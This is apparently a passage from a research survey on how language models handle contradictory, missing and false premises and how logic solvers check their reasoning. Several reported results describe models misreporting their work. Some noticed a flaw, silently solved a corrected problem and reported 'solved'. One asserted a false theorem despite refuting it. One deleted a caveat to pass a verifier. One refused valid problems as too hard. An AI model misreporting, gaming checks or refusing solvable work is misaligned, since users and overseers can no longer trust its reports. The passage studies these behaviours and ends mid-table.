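The Natural Number Game is a set of Lean exercises that build up arithmetic from a few axioms. Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, disguised its 68 theorems by scrambling the names of all the definitions, operations, axioms and theorems. The first line below is the theorem that 0 + n = n, and the second shows how it might look in disguise:

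```lean
theorem zero_add (n : MyNat) : add zero n = n
theorem w7Q_e   (n : Kx3)   : uR9 tB_ n = n
```

The prompt listed the definitions, the earlier theorems and the permitted tactics, so a model had everything it needed for a proof. Li used six levels of disguise, from none to complete, and asked each of five models for five proofs of every theorem at every level. Lean checked the proofs, and the models could not repair them.

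GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Li classes as general-purpose models, were significantly less accurate when the names were disguised. Accuracy didn't change significantly for the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, or for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which specializes in mathematics. A small effect remains possible for these three, especially GPT-5, whose p-value was 0.09. All five models took significantly longer to answer with disguised names.

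Nothing in this experiment contradicts what models learned in training. Familiar names can help a model find a proof, for instance by suggesting the usual induction, but Lean would reject a proof that relied on a fact missing from the file. The experiment therefore tests how much models depend on familiar names, and the reasoning models depended on them little. They might still have recognized arithmetic from its structure, although Li saw no model mention the original names or axioms.

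Partly disguising names sometimes did more harm than disguising them completely. The third of the six levels replaces only about 10% of characters, which leaves many names half readable. Li suggests that such names may distract a model with misleading associations.

### Problems with contradictory premises

If a problem's premises contradict each other, the useful response is to point out the conflict. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair has a valid problem and a version made impossible by changing one number or assumption. Two independent programs solved every valid problem and confirmed that every altered one was impossible.

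One pair describes a loaded beam resting on a bed that can push up on it but can't pull it down. The loads make the left end lift by 3.49 mm. In the valid version, a gauge at that end shows this movement. In the flawed version, the gauge shows that the end has moved down by 2.84 mm. The prompt didn't warn that a problem might be flawed, but every reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". Four models responded to the flawed version in different ways:

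- GPT-6 Astra pointed out the contradiction and reported "cannot solve".
- Claude Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction, ignored the gauge, calculated the answer from the other data and reported "solved".
- Claude Sonnet 5 took the gauge as confirmation that the end had stayed down, although a correct check would have exposed the conflict.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 used the gauge reading in its calculation without questioning it.

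Fable's answer follows from the premises it kept. It also follows from the full set, but so does any other number, because the full set is contradictory. The useful result is the conditional claim without the gauge reading as a premise, and a reader needs to know that Fable dropped that premise.

Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each rejected all 30 flawed problems. Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 together missed 12 out of 90. All 12 of those replies stated the flaw, but 11 then solved a corrected problem and reported the original as solved, so these models' errors were mostly in reporting. Five of the 11 mentioned the correction only in prose, so software that read only the structured answer would miss it. Eight of the 12 misses were on the beam problems, where ignoring the gauge is a natural repair.

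Skill at solving problems doesn't fully explain the results. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 valid problems in a separate set and rejected 28 of the 30 flawed ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected 7. A high rejection count can also mislead. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 flawed problems and 14 valid ones, and always said the calculation was too hard to do by hand. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics that includes ill-posed questions, counts a refusal as wrong if it doesn't engage with the mathematics.

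Yang and Wang later retested four models and changed the reply format for half of the runs. The new format replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed", and a model that chose it had to name the type of defect and give a reason. In each cell below, the first number is for the original format and the second for the new one.

| Model | Flawed problems rejected | Valid problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 → 30 of 30 | 28 → 30 of 30 |
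| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 → 30 of 30 | 24 → 19 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 → 30 of 30 | 29 → 25 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 → 15 of 16 | 11 → 7 of 16 |

With the new format, three models rejected far more flawed problems, but three solved fewer of the valid ones. Scores on this test can also be unstable. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in three runs with the original format, then 12 about a day later with the same prompts. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether the model had changed or its scores normally varied that much.

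### Missing and invented premises

A problem can also lack a premise, and the person asking may supply one with no basis in the original text. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added such premises to school word problems. For one problem that gives no prices, a model replied that it couldn't work out the total in dollars when the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", but answered $42 when it began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3".

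Four small models flagged a problem as unanswerable 8 to 30 percentage points less often when the added premise gave them a number to use. Madiraju acknowledges that this may be legitimate conditional reasoning, since nobody had told the models to reject premises in the question. The claim "if each costs $3, the total is $42" is correct, and it becomes misleading only if someone repeats the total without the condition.

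The models' behavior is harder to defend in two of Madiraju's other results. In reading-comprehension problems, models sometimes wrote that the passage stated the invented fact. In another test, Madiraju either deleted a number near the end of a worked solution or replaced it with a wrong one. Gemma-4-E2B recovered the correct answer 98% of the time after a deletion but only 35% of the time after a replacement, even though it could have checked the number against the original problem.

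Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, trained models to handle missing premises. Suppose someone asks how far a train travels in three hours but doesn't give its speed. Their training scheme would reward or penalize possible replies as follows:

| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| "What is the train's speed?" | 1.0 |
| "It travels 3v kilometres, where v is its speed in km/h." | 0.6 |
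| "The question doesn't give enough information." | 0.3 |
| "Assuming 60 km/h, it travels 180 km." | −0.3 |
| "It travels 180 km." | −1.0 |

The second and fourth replies are both correct conditional claims. The second is more useful because it covers every speed, but penalizing the fourth could teach a model to avoid stating its assumptions even when an assumption is helpful.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, using only solvable problems, lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a test of 274 problems with missing premises from 22.8 to 8.7. Training it to say "I don't know" when appropriate raised the score to 48.7, and the new scheme raised it to 51.7. With the new scheme, the model scored slightly lower on ordinary school problems, at 91.5% compared with 93.9% after training only on solvable ones. GPT-5 graded the replies using the same categories that determined the rewards, so part of the gain may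 come from fitting those categories.

Prompting a model for this behaviour can reduce its accuracy. Madiraju told Gemma-4-E2B to label each question "answer", "ask" or "reject" before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and it correctly labelled only 5% of the contradictory ones, down from 30%. This was one prompt on one small model, so other prompts may work better.

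### Requests to prove false statements

A model asked to prove a theorem may assume that it is true. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a test made of 87 statements from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers, each altered to make it false, for instance by reversing an implication. A model passes if it responds that the statement is false or that it can't prove it. A model can pass without any mathematical skill by giving the second response. The table compares models' scores on this test with their scores on research questions that have a definite answer.

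| Model | False statements handled correctly | Research questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.7% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.7% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.2% | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5% | 58.0% |

*QEDBENCH* (2026) quotes an expert who graded an attempt by OpenAI's o3-deep-research to prove a false statement. According to the expert, the model had done all the work needed to refute the statement but still asserted that it was true.

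Models also accept false premises in ordinary questions. One question in *Quantum-Audit* (2026) assumes that Shor's algorithm, a quantum method for factoring numbers, solves all NP-complete problems. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 64.9% on 350 questions with false premises and 81.4% on 350 open-ended questions about quantum computing. The two sets contain different questions, so the gap only roughly measures the effect of a false premise.

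*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) found that models that reason before answering were only 2% to 11% more accurate on average. They still failed to challenge 37% to 70% of false claims when the question's wording presupposed them most strongly. The researchers read 240 replies in which two reasoning models had supported a false claim, and in 57% of them the model had expressed doubt in its reasoning.

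A model that does well on one test of this kind may do poorly on another. Arena reports that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models were far better than other companies' models at objecting to 100 nonsensical questions about subjects such as law, medicine and physics. But Claude Opus 4.6 claimed to prove nearly all of the false theorems in BrokenArXiv.

### What models take "if" to mean

To keep to a conditional premise, a model first has to interpret it. People judge "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working" odd, even if the TV nearly always works, because socks have nothing to do with televisions. Classical logic doesn't require the two parts of a conditional to be related, so anyone who can prove that the TV works can also prove the sentence about socks.

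Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2025), in *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, asked four models from 2024 to rate 144 conditionals set in everyday situations. The models separately rated the probability of B supposing A, the probability of "if A then B", and how acceptable the sentence was. All four rated a conditional higher when they had judged B more probable given A, but by very different amounts. A 10-point rise in that probability went with an estimated rise of 6.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B's ratings and 2.1 points in Qwen 2.5 72B's. Qwen gave more weight to whether A supported B, which Llama gave little weight until the prompt included three examples. The models' ratings broadly resembled those of people but were less consistent.

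People also take "if" to mean more than it does in logic. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou et al., 2026) compared 25 models with 313 people in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In one item, Mary says that if Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50. Paul doesn't mow it, and the question is whether it is true, based on what Mary says, that he got €50. People answered "no" to such questions more than 88% of the time, because they took "if" to mean "if and only if". In another item, Mary says that if John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven. John isn't hungry, but people answered such questions 57% of the time by saying that the pizza is there anyway.

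In classical logic, Mary's words settle neither question. Many models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept close to that literal reading and so rarely gave the expected answers. Others, including Llama 3.3 70B and Kimi K2, tended to read every "if" as "if and only if". Llama gave the expected answer to 97% of questions like the one about the lawn and 17% of those like the one about the pizza. The models did as well as people on control items, which stated whether the second half of the conditional was true. Training for reasoning made no significant difference to whether models gave humanlike answers.

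The wording of the lawn question complicates the scoring. "No" can mean that Paul didn't get the money, or only that Mary's words don't establish that he did. The models answered in free text, which may have made their meaning clearer, but the researchers had to code each answer as true or false.

Derivations need the literal reading, but a translation that uses it may leave out something the user meant. The difference shows up in Lean as a choice between two premises:

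```lean
(promise : mowed → paid)
(promise : mowed ↔ paid)
```

A proof that Paul didn't mow the lawn gives a proof that Mary didn't pay only under the second premise, because under the first Mary might have paid for some other reason. A model that reads "if" literally will fail to prove what the user expects, and one that reads it as "if and only if" may write the second premise without mentioning the added assumption.

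## Checking prose reasoning with a logic solver

Even if a model writes its argument in prose instead of Lean, we can check whether it kept to the stated premises. A program translates each step into formulas and passes them to a *solver*, such as Z3, which looks for a case in which all the formulas are true. If the solver finds one, it reports that the set of formulas is *satisfiable* and can display the case. If it establishes that there is none, it reports *unsatisfiable*. It may also stop without an answer.

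### The refutation test

To test whether premises entail a conclusion, a checker gives the solver the premises and the negation of the conclusion. If that set is unsatisfiable, the step is valid. If it is satisfiable, the case the solver found is a counterexample.

Suppose a school lets every parent of a pupil vote for its governors, and sends a letter to everyone who may vote. Omar is Lina's father, Lina is a pupil, and Nadia got a letter. From these premises a model writes: "Omar is the parent of a pupil. So he may vote. Nadia may vote too, because she got a letter." The checker first splits each sentence into its parts:

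| Sentence | Premises it uses | Background it adds | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Omar is Lina's father; Lina is a pupil | A father is a parent | Omar is the parent of a pupil |
| 2 | Every parent of a pupil may vote; sentence 1 | None | Omar may vote |
| 3 | Everyone who may vote gets a letter; Nadia got a letter | None | Nadia may vote |

The negated conclusion of sentence 1 is that Omar isn't the parent of any pupil. But the background makes Omar a parent of Lina, and Lina is a pupil, so the set is unsatisfiable and the sentence passes. Without the background, the sentence would fail, because "father" and "parent" would be unrelated symbols and the solver could make one true and the other false.

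Sentence 2 passes because "Omar may not vote" contradicts the school's rule and sentence 1. Sentence 3 looks like this in SMT-LIB, a standard input language for solvers:

```
(declare-const vote Bool)      ; Nadia may vote
(declare-const letter Bool)    ; Nadia got a letter
(assert (=> vote letter))      ; the school's rule, applied to Nadia
(assert letter)
(assert (not vote))            ; the negated conclusion
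(check-sat)
```

Z3 returns `sat`, with `letter` true and `vote` false. This could happen if, for example, the school also writes to cleaners who have no vote. Nadia may well have a vote, but these premises don't establish it.

A thorough check also tests whether the premises contradict each other, since any step from contradictory premises would pass. It can also add the conclusion to the premises without negating it, to see whether they rule it out or leave it open. In Nadia's case, they leave it open.

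### From whole problems to single steps

Early systems that combined language models with solvers, such as LINC and Logic-LM in 2023, translated a whole problem and let the solver work out the answer. This kept the model's own reasoning out of the answer, but the answer depended entirely on one translation. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these systems, gives an example of information lost in translation. Given that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*, the solver must decide whether Harry gains knowledge. A literal translation omits that Harry is a person and that *Walden* is a book, so the solver answers "uncertain". CLOVER, a 2025 system, handles complicated sentences better by breaking each sentence into smaller parts before translating it.

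Other researchers used provers to check reasoning that a model had already written. *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (2024) describes a method that turns a short explanation into a theorem with stated assumptions. If the proof fails, a model revises the explanation. In one example, the premise is that a smiling woman is playing the violin, and the conclusion is that a woman is playing an instrument. The proof fails unless the explanation states that a violin is an instrument.

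Longer arguments need a check at every step. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each step after the model has finished and also looks for premises the model left out. Another recent system, LogicTrack, checks each step before the model writes the next.

### LogicTrack

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, instruct a model to write every step in three parts, much like the columns of the table above. The background may contain only "linguistic bridges", such as synonyms and definitions, and must not fill logical gaps. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, translates the step into SMT-LIB, and Z3 runs the refutation test. LogicTrack then scores the step:

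score = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × validity

Fidelity is 1 if the formulas come from the given premises and not from the question, add only acceptable background, and don't contradict one another, and 0 otherwise. Validity is 1 if the formulas entail the conclusion, and 0 if they entail the opposite or if GPT-4o-mini repeatedly fails to produce formulas that Z3 can read. Undecided steps get a fraction, α. Hu and colleagues intend this partial credit for steps that are too hard for the solver, but by their definitions the sentence about Nadia seems to get it too, since the premises neither prove nor refute it.

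A step passes if it scores at least 0.8 and the average score so far is at least 0.5. If λ and α were both 0.5, the sentence about Omar's vote would score 1 and pass. The sentence about Nadia would score 0.75, and a valid inference from an invented premise would score 0.5, so both would fail.

When a step fails, LogicTrack discards it and prompts the model to write a new one from the same point, with an explanation of what went wrong. After two unsuccessful attempts, it keeps the highest-scoring one and moves on. A finished argument can therefore contain steps that never passed the check, with later steps built on them.

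Hu and colleagues tested seven small models on eight sets of problems, from puzzles with invented words to questions about tax law. The table shows percentages over all the problems, without and with LogicTrack.

| Model | Correct answers | Unverified steps | Correct answers with every step verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81.0 → 81.1 | 62.7 → 54.8 | 19.4 → 27.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7 → 78.5 | 37.3 → 19.0 | 21.5 → 46.6 |
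| GPT-5-nano | 68.5 → 70.4 | 38.3 → 25.7 | 26.1 → 39.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1 → 56.8 | 41.7 → 18.7 | 9.2 → 32.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.6 → 52.8 | 37.9 → 24.8 | 18.4 → 29.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.3 → 70.6 | 47.4 → 30.7 | 16.3 → 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.0 → 75.1 | 42.1 → 26.9 | 23.8 → 41.4 |

Verification improved much more consistently than accuracy. The share of unverified steps fell in 52 of the 56 combinations of model and problem set. Accuracy rose in 29, fell in 18 and stayed the same in nine.

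A model can produce fewer unverified steps without answering more questions correctly. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by people, Gemini's unverified steps fell from 75.6% to 27.8%, while its accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.6%. The percentages imply a set of 116 problems, so the drop in accuracy is from 92 correct answers to 90 and may be chance. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell more on LogiQA, a reading-comprehension test. Its unverified steps fell from 46% to 16%, but its correct answers also fell, apparently from 109 to 96 out of 176. A valid step can be useless for answering the question, and a model that has to satisfy a solver may produce steps that are easy to verify instead.

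Some of the gains in accuracy probably come from the extra attempts. On the tax problems, GPT-4o-mini answered 60.3% correctly on its own, 71.0% when LogicTrack scored only fidelity, and 73.2% when it scored only validity, so most of the improvement did not require the refutation test. But the test greatly reduced the share of steps that remained unverified, which was 37% with fidelity alone, 16% with validity alone, and 11% with both.

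Hu and colleagues also trained three of the models on about 6,000 records of LogicTrack's corrections, to teach them to notice and retract bad steps without a solver. The trained models gave more correct answers than LogicTrack, but fewer of their steps passed the solver's test. On FOLIO, Llama's accuracy rose from 48.3% to 61.2% after this training, and the share of its steps that were unverified rose from 41.9% to 47.4%.

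### Errors in the translation

Like Lean's kernel, a solver can't detect a mistranslation. In LogicTrack, GPT-4o-mini writes the translation and also checks whether it is faithful, so it may overlook its own mistakes.

Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) measured how often a solver gives the correct verdict on a wrong translation in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*. They compared 950 model-written translations of 197 problems with reference translations. In 260 cases, the solver gave the expected verdict even though the translation wasn't logically equivalent to the reference. For example, changing "greater than" to "less than" can change the meaning of a set of formulas but leave it satisfiable.

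To catch such errors, the researchers trained a model to judge a translation using the original problem and the formulas, without seeing the reference translation. Given one equivalent and one non-equivalent translation, the model ranks the equivalent one higher about 96% of the time. Both translations lead to the same verdict, so choosing by verdict alone would be right half the time. As with CLEVER's specifications, though, a translation that differs from the reference may still be a defensible reading of the problem.

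Ordinary reasoning is harder to check because models don't usually label their premises. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes ReasonDiag, which uses a language model to identify the earlier sentences that each sentence depends on. It then checks factual claims with web searches and logical steps with Z3. In a test on 13 long reasoning traces containing 1,171 checkable sentences, ReasonDiag found 80% of the errors that human annotators had marked, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were errors. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 66% of the errors, and 43% of the sentences it flagged were errors.

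The false alarms are partly deliberate, because ReasonDiag is meant to flag even a minor leap or unstated assumption, and both are common in ordinary prose. How it uses the solver is also unclear. The paper treats an unsatisfiable result as the sign of an error, which is the reverse of the refutation test. A program that added the conclusion without negating it would accept the sentence about Nadia.

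### Steps written in formal notation

A model can also write the formulas itself. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, trained Qwen2.5 7B to follow its prose reasoning with a list of inferences that a prover can check. They call the method PRoSFI. One problem has these premises, each supplied in English and as a formula:

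- h₁: If Hattie stands up for her principles, she gains community respect.
- h₂: If Candy stands up for her principles, she gains community respect.
- h₃: Hattie has moral courage.
- h₄: Everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles.

The question is whether it is true that Hattie does not gain community respect. In the model's list, each conclusion is a formula, given here in words:

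| Name | Depends on | Conclusion | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | h₃, h₄ | Hattie stands up for her principles | Apply h₄ to Hattie, then modus ponens |
| Answer | h₁, s1 | It is false that Hattie does not gain community respect | Modus ponens |

The prover checks that each conclusion follows from the lines it cites alone. A reader can see that the argument never uses h₂.

Under PRoSFI, the model earned 1 point for a correct answer with every step verified, 0.3 for a correct answer with a step that failed, and 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format. The researchers compared it with the same model trained only to give correct answers. On hard problems the two were almost equally accurate, at 93.0% and 91.3%. But the model trained with PRoSFI gave both a correct answer and sound reasoning on 76.1% of problems, compared with 22.0% for the model trained only on answers. The latter often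 relied on what words suggest. For example, it treated "not self-centered" as meaning "selfless", which the premises didn't say.

Training the model to write complete Lean proofs worked less well, and its reasoning was sound on 33.1% of the hard problems. Few of its proofs compiled, and those that did were usually a single general-purpose tactic that had little to do with the prose reasoning.

The soundness figures come from another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, which read the prose. Chen, Zhou and Zhang read ten of PRoSFI's outputs themselves and found invalid deductions in five, though ten is too few to estimate a rate. They also note that the list may not cover everything in the prose, so an argument can contain a mistake even when every listed inference passes.

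PRoSFI had an easier task than LogicTrack. Its premises came with correct formulas, so nobody had to translate them. The researchers also removed every problem whose answer was "uncertain", so the model never had to recognize that the premises were insufficient to settle a question.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a solver-based check to companies whose chatbots answer questions about rules, such as who qualifies for a refund. It announced the check's general release in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (August 2025).

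A company uploads a document, such as a staff handbook. Language models extract a list of variables, each with a description in English, and a set of rules in SMT-LIB. The variables and rules form a *policy*, which staff can inspect, test and correct before using it. The service then uses the rules as premises when it checks each answer.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains how the service divides up an exchange. The *premises* are facts about the user's situation, usually taken from the question, and the *claims* are what the answer asserts. Suppose a full-time employee with 18 months' service asks about parental leave, and the chatbot answers that the employee is eligible. The service translates the exchange and checks it against a rule:

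```
Premises:  isFullTime = true, tenureMonths = 18
Claim:     eligibleForParentalLeave = true
Rule:      (=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12))
               eligibleForParentalLeave)
```

The claim follows, so the verdict is "valid". In a paper about the service, An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, give a condition for each of its seven verdicts:

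| Verdict | When the service returns it |
|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and premises entail the claim |
| Invalid | The rules and premises entail the claim's negation |
| Satisfiable | They entail neither |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules |
| Translation ambiguous | Too few of the translating models agree |
| No translations | The text doesn't fit the policy's variables |
| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long |

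If a part-time employee asked the same question and the chatbot said no, the verdict under this rule would be "satisfiable". The rule makes certain full-time employees eligible but doesn't exclude anyone else. The handbook's author may have meant "only if", but someone would have to add that to the policy.

A "satisfiable" verdict comes with one case where the claim is true and one where it is false. In an example from An and colleagues, a senior with $35.40 asks about visiting a park in the low season, and a chatbot says the money isn't enough. The low-season price is $37.50. A 40% discount lowers it to $22.50, a processing fee raises it to $32.50, and tax brings it to $35.75, so the chatbot seems to be right.

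But the park also sells credits worth $1 for 60 cents each, and visitors who use them get a smaller discount of 25%. The fee is then $38.125 before tax. The senior can cover $15 of it with credits that cost $9 and pay the other $23.125 in cash, for a total of $35.34 with tax. The service found this case, although Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 had both judged the chatbot's answer correct.

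To reduce translation errors, several language models translate each exchange separately, and a solver tests whether their translations agree, though this can miss errors that the models share. In the main tests by An and colleagues, all three models' translations had to agree before the service gave a definite verdict.

A "valid" verdict also covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that the service might accept "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" if no variable records whether a note is fake. The service will probably list the fake note as an untranslated premise, but it only reports its findings and never blocks an answer, so the company's own software has to act on them.

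Rules also need care, because a rule without an "if" works as an axiom. If the policy states `eligibleForParentalLeave`, the solver treats everyone as eligible and returns the verdict "impossible" for a question from somebody who says they aren't.

### Amazon's test results

An and colleagues report that the service exceeds 99% "soundness", but they define this as the share of all decisions that aren't wrong approvals, so a service that never approved anything would score 100%. They tested 563 question-and-answer pairs three times each, using policies that nobody had corrected by hand. In these 1,689 decisions the service approved 179 answers, ten of them (about one in 18) wrongly, which gives a soundness of 99.4%. The service approved only 14.9% of the valid answers, and 42.4% of its decisions were correct overall.

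A panel of three language-model judges that had to agree approved 396 answers, 30 of them wrongly, or about one in 13. Its approvals were a little less reliable than Amazon's, but it gave more than twice as many. LINC wrongly approved only one answer, but it approved just 76 in total and failed to translate 696. An and colleagues argue that missed approvals matter less in regulated industries, because the chatbot can revise an answer or pass the question to a person.

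Revision produces more approvals. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of feedback raised the share of answers judged "valid" from 9% to 46%, but the service itself was the judge. In a similar experiment on the original test questions, the service approved 123 answers after up to ten rounds. The figures imply that the panel of model judges accepted about 70 of these, though the panel also rejects many good answers.

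Correcting the policy by hand seems to help. For Ryanair's refund rules, the service at first approved 13 of the test answers, two of them wrongly. After several hours of corrections, it approved 20 of the 44 valid answers and no invalid ones. The people making the corrections had already seen about two-thirds of the test answers.

One fault they found involved two rules. The first denied a refund to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and the second granted one to anyone denied boarding. The translation omitted that the second was an exception to the first, so a question from a passenger denied boarding received the verdict "impossible".

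All these figures come from Amazon, and the test data aren't public. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a similar system for checking contracts against company policies. It doesn't test Amazon's service, but it separates the effect of clearer rules from that of formal logic. When a language model made the decisions without a solver, rewriting vague policies as explicit rules raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4%. Some of the benefit of formalizing a policy may therefore come from having to write down its conditions.

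## Finding the premises that an argument leaves unstated

A solver can test a step only against written premises, and prose arguments usually leave some premises out. "The forecast is for rain, so take an umbrella" depends on a link between forecasts and umbrellas that people rarely state. Logicians call such an argument an *enthymeme*. LogicTrack lets a model add only synonyms and definitions, and PRoSFI starts from a complete list of premises. VeriCoT, built by Feng and colleagues, instead tries to identify the premises that a finished argument needs.

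### VeriCoT's example

Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with a parent, Bob. Under the rules in a document, benefits go to any child under 21 who lives with a parent. Asked whether Charlie qualifies in 2023, a model reasons in four steps:

1. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob.
2. Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023.
3. A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies.
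4. Therefore Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023.

VeriCoT takes the steps in order. A language model translates each one into SMT-LIB, reusing symbols from earlier steps and declaring new ones where necessary. If several attempts fail, VeriCoT marks the step "untranslatable". Z3 applies the refutation test to each translated step. The step passes if the statements established so far entail it, and VeriCoT reports a contradiction if they entail its negation.

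Otherwise, a model proposes premises in English, drawn from the question, the document or common sense. VeriCoT translates them, discards any that conflict with the established statements, and adds the rest. If the step still doesn't follow, VeriCoT calls it "ungrounded". Charlie's case needs three additions:

| Step | Premise added | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same statement | Question |
| 2 | Someone's age is at most the current year minus their birth year | Common sense |
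| 3 | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies | Document |
| 4 | None | |

A solver would accept "the sky is purple" as a premise as readily as the rule about ages. VeriCoT can therefore also use a language model to judge whether the document supports each premise taken from it, and whether each commonsense premise is acceptable.

Feng and colleagues mistakenly write that if step 2 had been "Charlie is at most 15", VeriCoT would have found that the rule about ages contradicts it. The rule makes Charlie at most 18, which is consistent with being at most 15, since Charlie could be ten. The step would be ungrounded by the paper's own definitions. A contradiction would also require a lower limit, such as "someone's age is at least the current year minus their birth year, minus one", which makes Charlie at least 17. The mistake is easy to make because everyone knows the lower limit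 and assumes it without noticing.

The solver also wouldn't stop a model from adding a false premise that makes the false step follow. The premise "Someone's age is at most the current year minus their birth year, minus three" is consistent with step 1 and implies that Charlie is at most 15, so only the judge could reject it.

One real failure in the paper also shows that VeriCoT's verdict depends on which premises it has collected. In a puzzle about animals, a model wrote that the mouse eats the tiger and that nothing else eats anything. This step is false because the puzzle includes the sentence "The rabbit eats the dog". VeriCoT reported the step only as ungrounded because it hadn't collected that sentence as a premise.

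### VeriCoT's results

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three sets of questions.

| Test | Arguments that passed | Correct answers among those | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (invented facts and rules) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

The third column, which the paper calls "precision", measures whether the answers are correct, not whether the arguments are sound, so a bad argument that passes still raises it if the answer is correct. On ProofWriter, arguments that pass are clearly more likely to have correct answers. The evidence from the other two tests is weak. On BioASQ, about 86 arguments passed and 72 or 73 of them had the correct answer, compared with the 70 we would expect from the overall accuracy. On SARA, 56 passed and 48 or 49 had the correct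 answer, compared with an expected 45.

Without the search for premises, only 3.3% of arguments passed on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA. Nearly all of VeriCoT's successes therefore depended on premises it had added. Model judges rated those premises as follows:

| Judgment | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text supports the premise taken from it | 96.4% | 87.3% | 93.5% |
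| The commonsense premise is acceptable | 90.5% | 93.0% | 83.9% |
| The commonsense premise is necessary | 77.4% | 81.1% | 77.0% |

These scores are for single premises, but an argument usually needs several. If 87.3% of premises are sound and errors are independent, about half of all lists of five premises will contain at least one unsound premise.

### Arguments that passed after revision

VeriCoT can also send its findings back to the model and prompt it for a better argument. This raised the pass rates to 60.1% on ProofWriter, 33.4% on BioASQ and 25.2% on SARA. But two of the published examples show that an argument can pass without becoming more reliable.

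In one example, the question is whether a section of tax law applies to Alice, who paid Bob for farm work. The model had noted that because Alice was an American employer, there might be questions of jurisdiction that the text it was given didn't settle. VeriCoT couldn't translate "might" into a formula, so the model deleted the caveat, and the argument passed. VeriCoT had also added a premise, labelled "commonsense", that the section covers anyone who does agricultural labour. The formula for this premise is identical to part of the step it supports.

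The other example asks whether connexin hemichannels, a kind of pore in cell membranes, can deliver drugs. The first argument failed because hemichannels admit only molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass), while the drugs in question are heavier. The revised argument passed with these premises, among others:

- Hemichannels admit only molecules of up to 1,000 daltons.
- Macromolecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons.
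- Cx43 channels admit macromolecules.
- Cx43 channels are hemichannels.

The four premises together imply that if a single Cx43 channel exists, then macromolecules don't. They still contain the conflict that made the first argument fail, but the solver doesn't report it because all four are true in a world without macromolecules. To catch such a conflict, a consistency check on general rules has to include a case in which the things the rules describe exist.

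### Studies of enthymemes

Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, tested whether adding premises lets a solver confirm everyday arguments. (Xuyao Feng is not the Feng who led the work on VeriCoT.) Each item has a stated premise, a claim, and two candidates for the missing premise. In one item, a person looks forward to reading the comments under an article and claims that comment sections have not failed. The helpful candidate is that comments are a welcome distraction from work, and the unhelpful one is that they always distract the person from work.

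The language model DeepSeek V3.2 also wrote chains of one to three statements leading to each claim, and others leading away from it. Software translated every sentence into formulas. The table shows how often the solver confirmed the claim using only premises meant to support it, on 250 items from each dataset.

| Dataset | No added premise | Dataset's own premise | One model-written statement | Two | Three |
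|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI (short stories) | 49.6% | 52.0% | 62.4% | 66.0% | 71.6% |
| ARCT (debates) | 27.6% | 29.2% | 48.0% | 49.6% | 56.0% |

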